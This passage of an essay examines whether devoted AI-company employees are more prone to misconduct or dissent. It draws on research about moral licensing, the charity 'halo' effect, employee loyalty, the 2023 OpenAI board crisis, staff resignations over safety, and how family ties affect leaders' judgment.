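How people view their own good deeds may also affect what they do next. Donnelly and colleagues list 2014 research by Susewind and Hoelzl, which found that thinking about *progress* towards a moral value leads to licensing, while thinking about *commitment* to it leads to consistency. Someone on a diet who sees a week of salads as progress may feel they have earned some cake, but if they see it as evidence of their commitment to eating well, they may keep going. Another experiment on the same list found that people who believed they had made progress towards being egalitarian then sat farther away from Black people.

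The cost of the good deed may also matter. Gneezy and colleagues found in 2012 that good deeds that cost nothing led to licensing and costly ones to consistency, presumably because people learn more about what they value from making a sacrifice. Donnelly and colleagues present both findings as possible answers to a question that researchers still don't understand well. Neither finding is secure, given how few licensing studies they could replicate.

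If these findings hold up, they are good news about devoted people, because someone who has sacrificed evenings, friendships or money for a cause is unlikely to feel that they have done enough. When Vendrov doubted Anthropic's strategy, he concluded that he should work harder, which is the opposite of licensing. Ordinary staff who are proud of their company's record might be more prone to licensing. A company that celebrates how many safety papers it has published encourages employees to think about progress, and its founders' pledges to give away most of their wealth could have the same effect on people who have given up nothing themselves.

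But commitment makes people consistent only with the goal they are committed to. Carla wants AI to harm nobody, so consistency means running the safety test even when it delays a launch. Ben is committed to beating a reckless rival, so he is being consistent when he cancels the outside testing. He doesn't need earlier good deeds to excuse the cancellation, because he thinks it is another good deed.

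### The organisational halo

Isabel de Bruin Cardoso, a researcher at the Rotterdam School of Management, studied this kind of reasoning in charities and other non-governmental organisations and called it the NGO halo effect. The halo forms when members glorify the organisation, so that its goodness seems beyond question. Simply believing that a charity does good, which is often true, is not enough. In a 2023 survey of 256 charity employees, described in the school's *New research reveals how charities' moral goodness is associated with their unethical behaviour*, respondents strongly believed that their cause was "sacred" and "extraordinarily important".

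*Exploring the dark side of NGO moral goodness* explains how each part of the halo could lead to misconduct. People who glorify the mission may put it ahead of everything else and decide that the end justifies the means (moral justification). Those who glorify the organisation's morals may rank them above the law or other people's norms (moral superiority). Those who glorify its people may see no need to supervise them and may dismiss signs of wrongdoing (moral naivety). The examples below are invented.

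| | In a charity | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | An aid worker fakes a permit because the medicine has to get through | A manager hides a failed test because a delay would help a worse company |
| Moral superiority | A director ignores labour law because staff should be glad to make sacrifices | An executive ignores a reporting rule because the company's own safety policy is stricter |
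| Moral naivety | Nobody audits the treasurer, who has given twenty years to the cause | Nobody rechecks a colleague's safety results, because she cares more than anyone |

Moral justification closely resembles the moral disengagement that Bélanger found among obsessive activists. But people can have a halo without being obsessed, and with moral naivety, the person who fails to check may be entirely honest. An honest team could miss a serious fault for months because everyone assumes such good colleagues must have looked for it.

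Some real cases are much worse. In Erasmus Magazine's *Why charities sometimes do bad things*, de Bruin Cardoso pointed to Oxfam, whose staff abused and exploited women and girls in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. She said executives knew about this and hid it. Moral justification could explain the concealment, if the executives told themselves that a scandal would reduce donations and so hurt the people Oxfam helped. They may also have been protecting their own careers, and believing in the charity's goodness would have given them a nobler reason for hiding the abuse.

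### What charity workers reported

*How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* (2024) reports De Bruin Cardoso's interviews with 34 charity staff and volunteers, who described 151 cases of unethical behaviour of 17 types. The paper links 92% of the cases to the halo. Moral naivety, or too much trust in good people, accounted for 45% of all cases. That was roughly twice the share for moral justification, or deciding that the end justified the means, which accounted for 22%. Moral superiority accounted for another 25%.

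The interviews show that people in charities reason in these ways, but they cannot show how common misconduct is or how often a halo causes it. Suppose a researcher collects 151 car accidents and finds that the radio was on in 92% of them. This would suggest that the radio contributes to accidents only if it was on less often during other journeys. Likewise, most charity workers may glorify their organisation a little, including the great majority who never do anything wrong. Interviews about misconduct also leave out the times when a strong belief in the mission kept someone honest. The percentages also depend on how the researchers classified each story. For example, they could attribute a manager's failure to audit a treasurer to a halo when the manager was simply busy.

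A survey can give better evidence, because it includes people with weaker halos and people who have seen little misconduct. In her doctoral thesis, de Bruin Cardoso developed a questionnaire to measure the halo, using two studies with 804 participants in total. She found that the halo had a moderate, statistically significant positive effect on unethical behaviour. In *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices* (2025), de Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein likewise report that glorifying the mission, the organisation's morals and its people were each associated with more unethical behaviour.

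In the surveys, the halo was stronger where misconduct was more common. This is somewhat surprising, since one would expect people who have seen wrongdoing at a charity to become disillusioned with it. However, a correlation between questionnaire answers can't show that the halo came first. People who have already bent the rules for a charity may glorify it afterwards, because it is more comfortable to have broken rules for a sacred cause than for a mediocre one.

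Charities also differ from AI companies. Most charity workers accept modest pay, which may strengthen their belief that their colleagues are good, whereas employees who have become very rich have an obvious reason to question one another's motives. But charity workers seldom believe that humanity's survival depends on their particular organisation. And a company that tests every recruit's values, as Anthropic does, gives its staff a reason to think that all their colleagues are trustworthy. Even if the test works well, that could make moral naivety more likely, because good people also make mistakes.

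### Which mechanism fits a devoted developer?

Licensing and the halo lead to different predictions. Someone who feels licensed by good deeds may misbehave in any part of life, including for personal gain, so a celebrated safety researcher might cheat on expenses. If a halo is the cause, the misconduct should help the organisation or be something others overlook because they trust the person responsible. The same researcher would claim expenses honestly but write a misleading safety report. Licensing should also come and go, rising after an award or a donation, while a halo should last as long as the person believes in the organisation.

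The halo fits a totally devoted developer better than licensing does. Such a person has given up most of what a selfish person would want, so they have little use for a licence to be selfish. They also find their work meaningful and think of it as a commitment, and under those conditions studies of licensing tend to find that good behaviour leads to more good behaviour, if they find any effect. But a devoted developer may be tempted to break a rule for the sake of the mission, and the halo explains how that could feel like the right thing to do. The evidence for the halo is thinner than the evidence on licensing, since it comes largely from one research group and entirely from charities. However, much of the licensing research has failed under rigorous testing, and researchers have not yet tested the halo as rigorously.

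Moral licensing may still matter for how other people treat devoted developers. If a good record mainly makes other people more tolerant, then journalists, regulators and investors are part of the problem. They could give a company known for its caution the benefit of the doubt over an omission that would cause a scandal at a less respected rival, even if the company's leaders felt no sense of entitlement.

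Ordinary supervision is a partial remedy for the halo, particularly for moral naivety. De Bruin Cardoso, writing for Transforming Society, recommended balancing trust in colleagues with codes of conduct and procedures for whistleblowers. In the larger experiment by Burbano and Chiles, workers who got both a message about values and a warning that someone might monitor them cheated no more than those who got only the message, and on most measures they cheated slightly less. Managers in a mission-driven company may still worry that checking up on people will undermine the shared values that keep them honest, and the experiment gives this worry some support. Values messages did little extra good among workers who had been warned, and those workers were less likely to say that the employer trusted its workers (72% compared with 78%).

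## Do devoted insiders speak up or close ranks?

Outsiders seldom see an AI company's test results or hear its arguments about launch dates, so they depend on insiders to object when something goes wrong. If Ben cancels the outside testing and lies about the reason, only a few colleagues could notice. Their devotion might lead them to keep quiet to protect the company, or it might make them angrier than anyone else because they joined to make AI safe.

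### Institutions that want the whole person

The sociologist Lewis Coser gave the classic account of why devoted insiders might keep quiet. In *Greedy Institutions* (1974), he described organisations that seek undivided loyalty and try to weaken their members' ties to anyone else. Unlike prisons, they rely on their members' consent. Coser's examples included the Jesuits, Lenin's Bolsheviks and American utopian communities. Some of those communities demanded celibacy, while others let members sleep with one another but discouraged couples. Coser thought both rules served the same purpose, because two people in love may care more about each other than about the community.

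Coser also wrote about rulers who filled their courts with eunuchs and foreigners. These servants had no families or local allies, so they depended entirely on the ruler and had good reason to keep his secrets. The free housing that the startup Sonatic advertised would create a mild version of this dependence, since an employee who quit would also have to move. But Coser chose his cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often undivided commitment leads to silence.

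### Breaking rules for the employer

Employees sometimes lie to customers, sell unsafe products or shred documents to help their employer. Psychologists call this unethical pro-organisational behaviour. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, predicted that it would be more common among employees who identify strongly with their organisation, meaning that they see it as part of who they are. According to BYU News' *Why employees do bad things for companies they love*, they were surprised when their two field studies linked identification to misconduct only among employees who also believed strongly in returning favours. Employees with that belief have a large favour to return if an AI company has made them rich.

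Later research did find a small overall link between identifying with an employer and acting unethically on its behalf. *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi, 2023) combined 31 samples totaling 8,861 participants and found a correlation of 0.19, which means identification accounts for less than 4% of the variation in such acts.

Attachment to a boss may matter too. Luan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)*, pooled 67 samples and found more unethical behaviour on the organisation's behalf among people who identified with their supervisors. Even ethical leaders had mixed effects. Their staff were less inclined to excuse misconduct to themselves, but also had better relationships with their boss, which were associated with more of this behaviour.

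Loyalty may not be the main motive, though. Another meta-analysis, *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024), found that this misconduct had an average correlation of 0.09 with measures that reflect a wish to help the employer and 0.33 with those that reflect self-interest. Someone who hides a failed test may be thinking about a promotion. At an AI company, where staff own shares, employees may not know whether they did it for the company or for the money.

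These averages come from ordinary employees and might miss what happens at the extreme. *Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of the harmful effects of identification, describes people who come to rely almost entirely on belonging to an organisation to meet their needs. They may overwork, suppress their disagreements and support unethical behaviour. Ben is close to this description, but few people in a typical workplace survey would be.

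### When loyal members object

The psychologist Dominic Packer made a different prediction in his 2008 normative conflict model. Members who identify strongly with a group usually follow its norms more closely than others do, but Packer argued that they become more likely to challenge a norm once they think it is harming the group, because they care enough to make the effort. Members who care less tend to drift away.

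Experiments by Packer and Alison Chasteen supported this, with an important limit. Strongly identified members were willing to dissent after they thought about how a norm could harm the group, but not after they thought about how it could harm individuals. If this carries over to AI companies, staff might protest against a policy that could ruin the company's reputation and overlook one that hurts a few users.

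Loyal members may also feel torn between keeping the group stable now and improving it over time. *The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions* reports two experiments that varied how abstractly people were thinking, because abstract thinking favours long-term goals. Strongly identified members were more willing to dissent when they were thinking abstractly. Engineers close to a launch are probably thinking mostly about the launch, so long hours and constant deadlines could reduce dissent even among people who would object if they had more time to think.

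People also resist authority when they see an issue as a matter of right and wrong. The psychologist Linda Skitka calls this moral conviction. It differs from strong feeling alone, since a football fan can adore one team without thinking that other fans are doing wrong. For a study published in 2009, Skitka, Bauman and Lytle surveyed 727 American adults before and after the Supreme Court ruled on Oregon's assisted suicide law. Those with stronger moral convictions about assisted suicide trusted the court less to decide the matter. In later research by Skitka and colleagues, students who opposed torture on moral grounds were less likely to give way when the rest of their group seemed to support it.

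Moral conviction would help an engineer stand up to a chief executive, but it can also make people care less about procedure. In 2001 Skitka and Houston found that people who were sure a defendant was guilty thought his death about equally fair whether he was executed after a proper trial or killed by a vigilante. An engineer with the same attitude might ignore a regulator or a board that had the right to overrule them.

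Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed American zookeepers and then surveyed keepers at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Keepers who felt called to the job were more likely to see it as a moral duty and to give up pay, free time and comfort for it, but they also held their zoo to a higher standard.

In BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices*, Thompson suggested that managers may pay such people less "because they know you won't quit". Low pay might also lead keepers to see their work as a calling, because they need a way to explain to themselves why they stay. But he warned that these keepers could also make trouble for management, because when they disagree with a decision, they feel "moral outrage" where others would feel disappointed.

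### What they are devoted to

Researchers who found silence and researchers who found protest were often studying devotion to different things. Umphress and colleagues measured attachment to an employer, while many zookeepers love the animals and judge the zoo by how it treats them. Suppose Carla and Dev have a colleague, Eli, who is totally devoted to the founder. The three would probably react differently to a risky launch.

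| | The launch could ruin the company | The launch would help the company and harm outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Carla (cause) | Objects if it also makes AI more dangerous | Objects |
| Dev (company) | Objects | Helps, or says nothing |
| Eli (founder) | Does what the founder wants | Does what the founder wants |

Devotion can lead Carla to oppose the company itself. It can also lead Dev to oppose the company's leaders, as Packer's model predicts, but he would do so only for the company's own good. Outsiders therefore have the most reason to want people like Carla there, and the culture interview may help Anthropic find them.

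But Carla may come to believe that her company is the cause's best hope. She would then think that anything that weakens the company makes AI more dangerous, and in a dispute she might behave just like Dev.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's structure allowed the mission and the company to come into open conflict. A nonprofit board controlled the business, and the directors' duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

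One of the four was Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. He and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had raised concerns about Altman in secret. In a 2025 deposition for a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, Sutskever said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

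The board made Murati interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest that day, and investors and staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, then announced it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team.

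On Monday, employees published a letter saying they might follow the two men to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated them and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept a seat.

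This looks like a company closing ranks around its leader, but the staff were also defying the people with legal authority over them, and they said they were doing it for the mission. As evidence that the board was unfit, their letter cited the directors' remark to executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The directors had a point, since a charity exists to serve its purpose and the business was only a means to it. Either the signatories valued the company for itself, or they could not see how the mission would survive without it.

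Many may also have been thinking about money. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, nearly three times its value earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he came back. An employee who cared only about money would have signed the letter, and so would one who sincerely believed Altman was good for humanity.

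The threat also carried little risk for those who signed, because the letter said that Microsoft had jobs for everyone. Once nine in ten colleagues had signed, anyone who refused would have stood out.

Employees also knew little about the reasons for the dismissal, because the board had barely explained it. Fuller accounts came later. In March 2024 OpenAI summarised a law firm's review, which found that a breakdown of trust had led to the dismissal, not worries about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required it. Two months later Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it. The letter shows how hard it is for a board to remove a leader whose staff will threaten to leave with him. But the 700 people who signed it had not heard Toner's account, so it doesn't show that they would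 have excused the conduct she described.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Some of the people at OpenAI who worried most about safety left over the following year. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

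Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had left in April because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times valued the shares at about $1.7 million.

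The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox that May. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to carry out the threat. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

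Anthropic had used similar promises in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that this conflicted with the company's mission, and said Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Such agreements make silence hard to interpret. Before May 2024, an outsider might have assumed that OpenAI's former staff were content because few of them complained.

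In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public after other methods had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

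All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter withheld their names. Seven months earlier, more than 700 of the company's staff had signed a letter supporting its chief executive, Sam Altman. Many more people may simply have agreed with the earlier letter, but the four evidently thought criticising the company was riskier than defending Altman.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years in the industry, starting at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and said his fears were not a "marketing stunt" (Huamani, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). He also called on other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

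According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete. He did not accuse either company of faking it. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such powerful technology. He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

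Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing ahead. His resignation is therefore better evidence of how people at Anthropic reason than of wrongdoing by the company.

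Several colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He added that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to make AI far smarter than people act as people intend. Two other safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate" (Fortune, 2026).

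An Anthropic spokesperson told City AM, in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, that the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks", and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow down. According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Dario Amodei went further, writing "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan to keep building. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that both men had signed an appeal from more than a thousand AI researchers.

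Anthropic deserves credit that its staff could say this under their own names, which the OpenAI employees of 2024 did not feel able to do. But saying that AI might kill everyone is hardly rebellious at a company that warns of existential risk in its own share prospectus. A harder test would be whether an employee could publicly oppose the release of a particular model and keep their job.

Hubinger and Coxon also show that devotion to the cause does not determine what a person will do. They seem to agree about the danger, but Hubinger stayed and Coxon left. Coxon soon broke with the company completely. Nolan reported that Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, to demand a ban on using AI to build ever more powerful AI without human direction.

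### What leaving costs

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because none vested until six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. The sacrifice makes it easier to believe he was sincere, though it doesn't show he was right. He also still owned OpenAI shares, so he could absorb the loss more easily than someone whose whole fortune was at Anthropic.

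People who have worked at a company longer usually know more about what goes on there, and they may have more to lose by speaking up. A researcher who has been there for three years may have seen several launches but still be waiting for shares worth millions to vest. Once the shares vest, the money can make speaking up easier. Someone with $40 million in the bank can afford to resign, so the richest staff may be the freest to object.

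Wealth can't replace friends, though. Ana would still have her choir if she quit, but Ben would lose his work and probably most of the people he talks to. They might not forgive him for leaving. *Redefining Loyalty* (2026) notes that groups often vilify members who break with their norms as traitors, or dismiss them as people who no longer care.

Ben also broke off an engagement for this work. To conclude that the company is making the world more dangerous, he would have to accept that he gave up that relationship for nothing. Finding a flaw in the argument for that conclusion would be much less painful. Total devotion may therefore keep people like him from forming the doubts that would lead them to speak up.

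Devotion could also weaken insiders' influence when they do speak up. A manager has to take a complaint seriously if the person might leave, and everyone can see that Ben won't. The zookeepers had this problem, if Thompson is right that managers paid them less because they would stay anyway. By contrast, OpenAI's staff prevailed in 2023 partly because they had somewhere else to go.

### After the critics go

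When people do leave, the company loses their objections. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, even though they would have fought hardest to improve it. He thought loyalty could help by keeping them inside long enough to complain.

Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, 40 of whom think it is reckless. In one year half of these critics leave, along with a tenth of the others. That leaves 20 critics and 54 supporters:

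54 / (20 + 54) ≈ 73%

Some researchers who distrusted the company have left, so the share who trust it has risen from 60% to 73%, although nobody has changed their mind. The chief executive could easily take this as a sign that the company's safety work is improving. If the company then replaces those who left with recruits who admire it, the share will rise further.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the long-term safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He did not think the people who left had coordinated, and described them as individually giving up. But some may have left for other reasons, and OpenAI could have moved or hired others to do similar work.

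More departures followed in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, and Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who objected to its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, announced in the same week that they were leaving, according to Global News. Sharma planned to write and study poetry. Fortune counted Coxon's exit as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at leading AI companies since 2023. That is a small number for an industry with thousands of employees, though it excludes anyone who left without public comment.

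Critics can sometimes do more from outside. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. A researcher with four months at Anthropic could hardly have had that much influence by staying. But most people who resign don't get such an audience, and they must then judge the company without seeing its internal test results.

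Other worried insiders leave for a competitor, as Leike did, or start one, as Anthropic's founders did. When those founders left, OpenAI lost some of the people most likely to argue for caution and then had to race a new rival.

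## Do family, friends and outside interests steady judgment?

In a Bloomberg interview in June 2025, four months after his son was born, Sam Altman recalled that a lot of people had told him they were happy he was having a child because they thought he would "make better decisions for humanity as a whole". *Sam Altman says colleagues are glad he's a dad now* (Smith, 2025) quotes him as saying that fatherhood had "totally rewired all of my priorities". But he said he had "really wanted to get it right before" when making decisions for humanity, and still did.

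People who expect parents to make better decisions could mean that parents care more about how things turn out, or that they have better judgment. Someone who already wants AI to go well has little need to care more, so a child would have to help in some other way, perhaps by making the parent notice different things or slow down. Altman's decisions can't show whether this happens, because OpenAI changed so much for other reasons in the same period. Researchers have to compare large groups, and group averages are no reason to trust or distrust a particular person for having or lacking a family.

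### Rulers without families

Philosophers have argued about this since Plato, who wanted rulers to have no families. In the *Republic*, the guardians of his ideal city own no houses, land or money. They live and eat together and have children in common, so no parent knows which child is theirs. Plato thought cities become divided when citizens call different things "mine" and each takes whatever he can home to his own wife and children. He expected guardians with nothing of their own to rejoice and grieve over the same events, much as the whole body suffers when someone hurts a finger.

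Aristotle replied in the *Politics* that affection shared so widely becomes diluted, like a little sweet wine in a lot of water. He argued that people neglect what they share in favor of what is their own. If every citizen has a thousand sons and shares them equally with every other citizen, the fathers will neglect all the boys. Aristotle thought a boy would be better off as somebody's real cousin than as a son shared in this way.

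This objection only partly applies to AI developers who say they work for all of humanity. They may neglect particular people, as Aristotle would have expected, but those who work 90 hours a week care strongly about the mission.

Bernard Williams gave a different reason to want people to have lives of their own. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), he described ground projects, the commitments that give a person a reason to go on living. He thought morality could not reasonably demand that people give these up for the greatest overall good, because without them people would have little reason to care about anything, including morality. Ben, the engineer who has given up everything else for his company's mission, may have that mission as his ground project, so this argument doesn't count against him. But Williams added that most people have a network of such projects and that life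 would lose its meaning only if they lost most of them, whereas Ben could lose his all at once.

In *Moral Saints* (1982), Susan Wolf imagined a person whose every action is as morally good as possible, and was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were like that. She thought such a person would be too busy doing good to read novels or play the oboe, and worried that the moral virtues are "apt to crowd out the nonmoral virtues" (quoted in Sider, *Wolf on Moral Saints*). In *Saints* (1984), Adams replied that the people we actually think of as saints have rarely been dull and have joys nobody else can know. Albert Schweitzer, whom Kruglanski and colleagues counted as an extremist, kept a piano at his hospital in Africa.

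Wolf and Adams disagreed about whether a saint's life is attractive, but people who depend on AI developers might gladly accept developers who lead boring lives. Wolf's argument matters to them only if novels, music and friends also teach something that good judgment requires. Adams noted that saints tend to be charismatic, which may be less reassuring in a company, where colleagues might not check the work of someone they find magnetic.

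In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky (2022) made the more practical argument that maximising anything is dangerous unless you are sure you have picked the right thing to maximise. Holden Karnofsky was then a major funder of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can. He thought effective altruists mostly stayed out of trouble because they were sensible people, and that their ideas gave them little guidance on where to stop. He was also nervous about circles where people seemed to show off how little moderation they would accept. He became more worried two months later, when FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed.

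A small example shows how moderation protects against choosing the wrong goal. Suppose Ben has 100 hours to divide between his mission (*a*) and other things that might matter (*b*), such as finding out how the company's products affect people. Both have diminishing returns, so the good he does is

√*a* + √*b*

If he spends every hour on the mission, he gets √100 = 10. If he holds back 20 hours and *b* matters as much as *a*, he gets √80 + √20 ≈ 13.4, a third more. If he holds them back and *b* doesn't matter at all, he gets √80 ≈ 8.9, about a tenth less than if he had spent every hour on the mission. Holding back those hours is therefore worthwhile if he thinks there is more than about a 24% chance that *b* matters as much as *a*.

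A careful maximiser could work this out without having a family, but most people never need to, because their friends and children complain when neglected.

Defenders of impartial devotion can reply that attachments make people unfair. In 1793 William Godwin imagined a fire in which you can save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose books would benefit thousands, or his chambermaid. Godwin argued that you should save the archbishop even if the chambermaid is your mother, because there is no magic in the word "my". Few people would want a son who reasoned this way, but we do expect judges to step aside when a relative appears in court, and AI developers' decisions affect many families besides their own. An engineer whose father has a fatal disease may want to rush out a model that speeds up medical research. The wish is understandable, but everyone else would share the risk of a rushed release.

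Favouring relatives can also lead to bad appointments. In *Inside the Family Firm* (2007), Morten Bennedsen and colleagues studied Danish firms that replaced their chief executives. Simply comparing family successors with outsiders would be misleading, because struggling firms may choose differently from healthy ones. The researchers therefore used a difference that was a matter of luck, which was whether the departing chief executive's first child was a boy. If so, a relative was more likely to take over. They estimated that choosing a family member reduced a firm's operating return on assets by at least four percentage points.

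### How attachments might help

Attachments might steady a developer in several ways. A child gives its parents a stake in what the world will be like in sixty years. Friends who work elsewhere can point out that a plan sounds mad. Someone who is also a singer and a sister can admit that a project has failed without feeling that she has nothing left. An evening choir rehearsal gets a tired engineer away from work when she might otherwise make mistakes. A person can have one of these benefits without the others. For example, a father who married a colleague and sees only colleagues has a stake in the future, but no outsider to tell him that he is wrong.

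### A stake in the future

Caring more about the future can support opposite decisions. It gives a mother an extra reason to slow her company down if she thinks it is reckless, or to hurry if she thinks a rival is worse.

The most direct evidence on how fatherhood changes people in charge is not very encouraging. *Fatherhood and Managerial Style* (Dahl, Dezsö and Ross, 2012) used records from all but the smallest Danish firms between 1996 and 2006 to compare the pay of the same employees under the same male chief executive before and after he had a child. Employees earned about 0.2% less than they otherwise would have, or roughly $100 a year, while the chief executive's own pay rose by about 5%. The researchers suggest that new fathers try to get more of the firm's resources for their families.

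The change in employees' pay depended on the sex of the child and on whether it was the chief executive's first:

| New child | Women's pay | Men's pay |
|---|---|---|
| First child, a daughter | +1.1% | +0.6% |
| First child, a son | +0.8% | −0.5% |
| Later daughter | −0.1% (not significant) | −0.2% |
| Later son | −0.4% | −0.5% |

Dahl and colleagues think that a first daughter makes a man more concerned about other people, and that watching his wife become a mother makes him think more highly of women. They did not start with formal hypotheses, so these explanations are tentative. Men may also choose to have children when they expect their own pay to rise, or work harder afterwards and earn the increase. The differences between sons and daughters are more secure, because Danish parents effectively don't choose a child's sex. All of the effects on employees are small, but on average new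 fathers became slightly less generous to people outside the family, which is the opposite of what Altman's well-wishers would have predicted.

Cronqvist and Yu (2017), in *Shaped by Their Daughters*, reported a more hopeful result from a study of 416 chief executives of large American companies, who had 1,084 children between them. Companies whose chief executive had a daughter scored about 9.1% higher than the median company on a rating of social responsibility. That gap was about a quarter as large as the one associated with having a female chief executive, and it came mostly from the rating's scores for diversity, the environment and employee relations.

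Cronqvist and Yu compared chief executives who had daughters with others who had the same number of children but no daughters, so their result doesn't show that becoming a parent makes anyone more responsible. The group without daughters was probably small. About 104 of the 416 chief executives would have no daughter if they all had two children, and about 52 if they all had three. The researchers also couldn't find family details for every chief executive, though they report that the result held up when they checked for the bias this might cause.

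A similar finding about politicians has not held up. In 2008 the economist Ebonya Washington reported that members of the US House of Representatives voted more liberally on women's issues if they had more daughters. *Revisiting a Natural Experiment* (Green, Hyman-Metzger and colleagues, 2023) extended her data from four congresses to twenty, starting in 1981. In the years Washington studied, each extra daughter made a difference of 0.056 on a voting scale where Democrats and Republicans differed by 0.649. Across all twenty congresses, the figure was 0.019, and the true effect could easily be zero.

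Green and colleagues got much the same result as Washington for the period she studied, so a mistake on her part doesn't explain this. She seems to have happened to study an unusual group of legislators. The researchers suspect that a form of publication bias makes this common in natural experiments.

In *Daughters Do Not Affect Political Beliefs in a New Democracy*, Clayton, de Kadt and Dumas (2022) report that eleven of fourteen earlier studies in Western countries, some of them of politicians and judges, found that daughters made parents more feminist or left-wing. They found no such effect in a survey of more than 7,500 South Africans. They speculate that daughters change parents' minds only where women have real opportunities, but they also acknowledge growing doubts about the effect in the West. This does not refute the finding about chief executives, which concerns companies' policies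 rather than votes or opinions, but it is a good reason not to rely on that finding until other researchers have repeated it with different companies and years.

### Marriage and risk

Marriage might make powerful people more cautious. Roussanov and Savor (2014), in *Marriage and Managers' Attitudes to Risk*, studied American public companies between 1993 and 2008. Share prices were about a fifth more volatile at companies with single chief executives than at those with married ones. Most of this gap arose because single people tended to run smaller, younger companies. Adjusting for such differences shrank the gap to about 3%, although single chief executives also invested about 10% more. When risks specific to their company increased, married chief executives cut investment, but single ones did not.

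Roussanov and Savor favor the explanation that single executives take more risks because getting ahead of their peers would help them attract a more desirable partner, and they don't claim that marriage makes people wise. The difference in investment between single and married executives was smaller among older executives, which fits their explanation.

The study counted executives as single unless there was evidence of a marriage, because marital status was hard to find. Some of the "single" group may therefore have been married but private or obscure. Adjusting for how often the press mentioned each executive did not change the main result.

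Cautious people may also be more likely to marry, so the researchers used divorce laws to test whether marriage itself affects risk-taking. Nine states require couples to split equally the property they acquired during marriage, which makes divorce expensive for the richer partner, and chief executives in those states were more likely to be single. Companies there were also riskier than companies elsewhere, which would not be expected if marriage had no effect on risk-taking. However, the nine states include California, Texas and Washington, where companies may take more risks for reasons unrelated to their leaders' marriages. The researchers adjusted for industry and local economic conditions, but this may not have removed every difference.

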